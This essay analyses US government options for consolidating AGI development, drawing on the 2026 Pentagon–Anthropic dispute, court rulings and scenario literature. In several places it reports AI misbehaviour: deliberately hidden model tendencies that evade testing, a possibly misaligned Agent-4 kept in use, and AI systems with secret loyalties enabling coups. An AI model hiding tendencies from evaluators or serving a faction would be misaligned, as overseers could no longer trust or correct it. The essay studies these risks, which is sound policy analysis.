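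That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use.

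On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

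Writing the next day, Rozenshtein thought the Act might support a demand to drop the contract terms. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. He thought the government arguably had the better case because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because it would look like a demand for a new product. It might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training decisions as expression.

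Those questions never reached a court. Amodei refused on February 26. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act.

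When a lab refused, the government chose to stop buying from it and to punish it, but never entirely stopped wanting its product. Hegseth kept Claude available for a transition of up to six months. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos.

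### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026), and the company challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to do so on April 8. It weighed a limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

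Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a military system, and it doesn't allow a ban on all business between Anthropic and defense contractors. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. Lin also said the department is free to choose its own AI supplier.

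On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated it for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the Pentagon's action.

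The two courts also saw the technical risk differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the department tests each new model before use. Katsas thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's point is strong for models already delivered, but Katsas's is stronger for future ones, since tests might miss a tendency that a developer had deliberately hidden.

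For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, but Lin ruled against the wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress had other threats in mind.

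Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The concern is reasonable, but the department could have addressed it by changing suppliers. It also doesn't justify making contractors with no military AI work stop dealing with Anthropic.

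*AI 2027* leaves the courts out of its story partly on the grounds that they are too slow. The Anthropic case suggests that courts can act quickly enough but may decline to intervene. Lin blocked the government 17 days after the company sued, well within the month that the story allows for moving five companies' compute. But the D.C. Circuit was unwilling to interfere with the military during a conflict, and a president in an AI race with China would surely ask for the same deference.

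The threat itself also drew political criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the Act if he used it against American companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress has to keep renewing the Act, so losing that consensus could put its renewal at risk.

### What a takeover would cost

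Anthropic was worth $380 billion when Hegseth made his threat, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). When it listed its shares in November, investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. The compensation its owners would likely receive if the government took it over had therefore grown more than four and a half times in nine months. That compensation now equals nearly 6% of a $30 trillion economy, or about 12 times the yearly cost of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project at its peak.

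Cheng and Katzke cited the trillion-dollar valuations of 2024 as an argument against consolidation. Valuations have risen since then, and a government that waits for certainty about AGI may face a still higher price, because the evidence that convinced it would also excite investors. A market crash would lower the price.

Owning a lab wouldn't give the government all the machines it needs. Much of the compute belongs to cloud companies, and their $3 trillion of commitments includes leases that run for up to 30 years. A new owner would have to honour these contracts or pay to break them. Google also trains models on its own processors while others use Nvidia's, and engineers can't simply move software from one type of chip to the other.

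The weights are easier to move, but they quickly lose their value. The military already had copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, and its dispute with the company was over permission to use them. According to Lin, Anthropic can't update a deployed model like ordinary software and has to train a new one. A government that seized a lab's weights would have one generation of models and would soon fall behind unless it could also train the next.

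To take control of AGI development in practice, the government needs the researchers, and it has no easy way to keep them. An order under the Act binds a company, but its employees can still resign. California, where several leading labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Filing a brief is a much smaller step than resigning, so this doesn't show how many would leave a government project, but officials couldn't safely assume that they would all stay.

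How much a government would need a lab's staff depends on when it takes over. In 2026, a lab without its researchers would be worth far less. By late 2027 in *AI 2027*, AI systems do most of the research, so the project could keep working even if many staff left. A takeover during the intelligence explosion might therefore be easier to staff than an earlier one, but officials would have fewer experts to tell them whether the AI systems were safe.

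### Why officials may not need to seize anything

Most of these obstacles apply to coercion, but the scenarios mostly rely on consent, as did most of the government's dealings with AI companies in 2026. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth met Amodei. OpenAI then reached an agreement for classified settings. The government has influence because of its large budget and because it might use its legal powers. Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks a power can provide enough leverage even if no one invokes it.

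Some company leaders aren't opposed to a government role in principle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think nationalization very likely on the current course. Consent from leaders like him would solve many of the problems above. Researchers would be more likely to follow a chief executive they trust, and the companies could keep their data centers running under existing contracts.

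But the Anthropic dispute shows that a lab may refuse to consent even under heavy pressure. The company refused to change two conditions in one contract, even though this put much of its business at risk. It would presumably resist a merger with its competitors at least as strongly. A project that depends on agreement might therefore include most of the leading labs but not the one whose model the government most wants.

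Export controls give officials another option, as the Fable episode showed. Officials can use them to stop a lab from selling a model, but not to make the lab hand the model over or build one for the government. A president could still use export controls to make a voluntary agreement look more attractive.

These powers make it easier for the government to restrict labs or buy from them than to run them. Joint committees set up by contract and priority access to compute are therefore fairly plausible in law. A forced merger would probably require an act of Congress, or a president willing to break the law until the merger was complete.

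### Half of the companies for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a different route in 2026, public ownership of half of the largest AI companies. None of the security scenarios included this. The case for it is mainly about who should benefit from AI and have a say in it, and has little to do with national security.

Youngstown would be no obstacle, because Congress itself would be acting. Whether the government had to compensate owners would depend on how it acquired the shares. If it bought half of Anthropic at its listing price, it would pay about $875 billion for that company alone. Congress could instead levy a tax that companies pay in new shares. To give the public half, a company would have to issue as many new shares as already exist, which would halve each current owner's stake. The owners would certainly argue that the tax was really a seizure, and it is hard to predict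 how the courts would rule.

With half of the votes, the government could block a merger or the appointment of a director, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to impose its own choice. The small stakes Trump has discussed would give it far less power. The government would also hold shares in several companies at once, and they would remain competitors. A later president who wanted something like The Project would already be the largest shareholder in every lab he wanted to merge.

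## Whether a state-directed project would be secure, cautious and accountable

The scenarios rest on opposite assumptions about whether a president who lawfully put AGI development under one command would run the project well. Aschenbrenner expects courts, elections and military discipline to restrain a government project better than boards restrain companies. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and executives keeps a dangerous model running. In the other, according to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the superintelligence serves senior officials and company leaders, which gives them power over humanity's fate.

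Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most systematic comparison of one project with several. It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends partly on Forethought's view that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project, if they believed it would be more careful.

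### Guarding one project or several

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could give it the best protection available. But it would be a more valuable target. Forethought expects foreign states to attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies would have been, it would also have more people and buildings to protect.

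Better defenses would keep out many terrorists and small states, but China has the resources to respond by trying harder. Forethought therefore thinks that centralizing is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he wants The Project largely to stop Chinese spies.

Supporters of a national project can reply that competing companies are easier to spy on and that their security has been poor so far. Forethought answers that the government could guard several companies, or set strict standards and let them fund the work from their enormous expected profits. It sees no reason in principle why this would fail, but admits it has no special expertise in security. Whether either approach would work depends on how many sites the government can protect well, which nobody has tested.

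Centralisation also creates security risks. In *AI 2027*, centralisation quickly improves DeepCent's security but creates a single point of failure, so the company adds internal checks that slow its work. Katzke and Futerman point out that an enemy could more easily destroy a centralised project in one attack, and that intense surveillance might put off talented researchers.

### What China might do

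Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma over security. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from racing. If security works, China has a stronger reason to attack, and may do so before superintelligence makes its nuclear deterrent useless.

They see three ways out for the United States, all of them bad. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its power use, construction and supply chains. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

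An attack on American data centers would be extremely risky, since the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might expect a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack, to lead to only a limited war. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the one in the lead. This is weak evidence, because players risk much less than real leaders do.

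Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect sabotage. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) includes Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, among the technology leaders who warned against a "Manhattan Project"-style push for superintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the three men's argument that a rival would probably begin with spying and cyberattacks, then escalate if those failed. The three hope the threat of sabotage would deter both sides from racing, but it may not be credible enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis's critique, published by MIRI, of the changes their plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

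Even so, a government might decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with results that the United States considers equally bad. On these numbers it should build. But suppose the attempt also had a 15% chance of starting a ruinous war. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be

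1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.235,

or 23.5%, so holding back would be slightly better. A verified agreement that cut the Chinese risk below 10% would also change the answer, even with no risk of war.

This danger doesn't depend entirely on a national project. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan in August 2027, before the United States has merged any labs. Their reason is that a Taiwanese company still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. In December, after the merger gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The merger makes the American lead look permanent, but China fears the lead itself, so a private company with the same lead might alarm it almost as much.

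### Whether one project would slow down

Recent events have strengthened Aschenbrenner's argument that competing labs would rush through the intelligence explosion, while a merged project could pause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is at least three months ahead of its American rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts two of them only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. OpenBrain could then pause for only a month before losing its lead. If DeepCent were two months behind, as in *AI 2027*, merging the American labs would let them pause for two months.

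A single project, or a fast enough regulator, could apply one set of stopping rules to all American development. Promises by individual companies are a poor substitute. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it.

Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety. Companies examine each other's systems, and they may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Teams within a single project could also race each other.

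The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Pooling American compute might speed up the project and lengthen its lead, and it could later use part of that lead to work on safety. But China might pool its own resources in response, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. Forethought also worries that pausing would be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even if it had a comfortable lead.

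In one ending of *AI 2027*, outside pressure helps persuade the Oversight Committee to slow down. Secrecy would remove much of that pressure.

### Secrecy and outside experts

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues against secrecy. He expects any AGI project, public or private, to hide its strongest systems for some months. Only a few dozen people would then be trying to work out whether those systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

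He thinks that government involvement could make this worse. A company's leaders would have a reason to tell the president early, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew about it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the knowledge to judge the project's safety claims, and might avoid asking many outside experts because each could leak.

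Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept it secret from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. They failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union, and he says Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. A secret project can therefore be better hidden from a country's own institutions than from its main rival.

His proposals include publishing the scores of a company's best internal models and the argument that those models are safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to all models in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety arguments and looking for misalignment. The same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could criticise those decisions. By July 2026 he was telling Axios that companies should be transparent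 about everything except the model weights.

The main objection to openness is that it helps rivals. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can anyway and that China will learn what is happening. His argument is convincing for safety reports and test scores but less so for training methods, because knowing that a rival has built something is very different from knowing how. Giving 10,000 researchers access would also create opportunities for distillation, so the monitoring would have to be good.

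### Whether officials would know enough

Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent. In Situational Awareness, he claims only that leaving the job to startups would be worse, since they haven't shown the competence or seriousness it requires. The labs understand their models better than officials do, but being good at building a model may not make them good at deciding when to stop, especially if stopping would mean losing money and power.

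A degree or a publication record in AI may not be enough either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting people from the government's own AI testing center and from independent safety groups such as METR.

Officials need to understand both AI and China. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions the panic in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Later analysis suggested that people could have predicted R1's performance from existing trends. A government could judge China's progress better than companies because it has spies and satellites, but people who want a bigger project may be tempted to exaggerate the threat.

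The government's record in 2026 was mixed. It reviewed two of Anthropic's models and cleared them within three weeks, which suggests some technical ability. But the defense secretary threatened either to ban the company as a security risk or to compel it to supply its model.

### Who could stop the people in charge

Aschenbrenner relies on the institutions that have long restrained the American armed forces. These institutions work partly because a coup requires many people, and soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, or keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. The most likely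 plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, according to a summary of the paper.

This seriously weakens the case for trusting those institutions. A president whose armed forces relied on AI would need as little human help as the chief executives Aschenbrenner worries about. Generals can restrain a president by refusing illegal orders only if he needs them to carry those orders out. The long record of American institutions is therefore a poor guide to how they would perform once AI did most of their work, unless the AI also refused illegal orders.

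*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) accepts the need for a national project but calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the American nuclear chain of command keeps generals and technicians from launching a weapon on their own but lets the president order a launch without anyone else's consent.

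Courts and Congress could provide other checks. In the Anthropic dispute, one judge found that the government had unlawfully punished a critic, but an appeals court later deferred to the Pentagon. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act to address the issues in that dispute. According to *AI 161 Part 2*, the bill would require human involvement in any use of nuclear weapons and restrict autonomous weapons, though the restriction on autonomous weapons could be waived for up to a year at a time. Congress can respond to a public dispute like this one, but it would find it much harder to restrain a project it knew little about.

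Forethought argues that rival companies are a further check because they have the skill to notice abuse and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to sell AI to the rest of society, which then isn't left helpless against the leading project. A single project could imitate this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could ban it from lobbying or investing in the media. But these rules would be easier to reverse than real competition, and Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became very powerful.

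The best reply is that every rival is another group that might seize power, and that rivals may be too weak to stop the leader. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 eventually speeds up research 70-fold. At that rate, one month brings almost six years of ordinary progress, so even a company one month behind might be helpless. Rivals can restrain each other only if they stay close, which also gives them the strongest reason to race.

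Forethought suggests ways to keep rivals close to the leading developer without their having to win that race. One rule could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Another could require it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as computing power. Selling weights would give spies more places to steal them from.

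Some designs also fall between one project and several. A central project could do the basic training and safety testing, then share slightly weaker models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep training models but need a central body's approval for each large increase in capability. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems right, since a badly regulated race and an unaccountable monopoly could both be disastrous.

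### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to describe a good version of a centralised project, basing her proposals partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper doesn't give the number of interviews or show how many experts supported each idea, so the proposals are better read as informed suggestions than as a consensus.

The paper announces four priorities for the project but lists only three: continually assessing how hard alignment is, staying able to abandon the race if the project can't proceed safely, and planning from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty.

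The table compares her seven features with the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

| Feature | What it involves | What the committee has |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Required reports of dangerous capabilities, emergency channels and protection for dissenters | No formal system, so the public learns of the danger through a leak |
| Pause protocols | Agreed danger thresholds, and authority for technical staff to halt training briefly | A shutdown system for data centers, but no known thresholds or staff authority |
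| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts with binding powers from Congress | Binding votes, but by executives and officials under a contract |
| Audit and risk monitoring | An internal auditor and a separate team that estimates risk | Neither, though outside experts investigate in the slowdown ending |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and crisis plans, separate from the people building AGI | None of its own, though the White House and Pentagon have some plans |
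| Verification project | Tools to check compliance with an international agreement | None of its own, though both countries are working on such tools |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they speed up progress | No limit on speed, but a ban on unapproved changes to future models' goals in the slowdown ending |

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to approve consequential steps, such as using a new model inside the project, by a supermajority, but she doesn't say how large it should be. Such a rule could have changed the race ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A two-thirds rule would require seven of the ten votes, so the project would have to stop using it, while a three-fifths rule would let the proposal pass.

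Who sits on the board matters too. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas she wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding. Experts would have less to lose from a pause than OpenBrain's executives would, although a president could still look for candidates who agreed with him.

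Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would also have helped the worried researchers in *AI 2027*, who lose the vote in the race ending and can only hope they were wrong. They could have taken their case to an independent panel, stayed anonymous through a representative and appealed the decision. The most urgent warnings would go straight to the president through a channel modelled on the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

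The automated research plan would be the hardest feature to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that research moving 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. In September 2027, OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers in its secure group, while Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold. If ten people were just enough at normal speed, the company would need 500. The several dozen experts who join in the slowdown ending would be far too few unless AI could reliably do much of the checking.

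She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. She also wants technical teams to present a convincing safety case before each major step, but admits that nobody can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Both the president who had created it to beat China and his successor would have to accept the delay.

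Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope. Her board would judge whether a model was safe, while other officials decided how to use it. The enlarged committee in *AI 2027*, with its shared logs and joint control of the Spec, has stronger safeguards against concentration of power than her seven features provide. But she wants a crisis plan in case people inside the project attempt a coup, and says it might require military intervention. By then, the armed forces might depend on the same AI that the plotters controlled.
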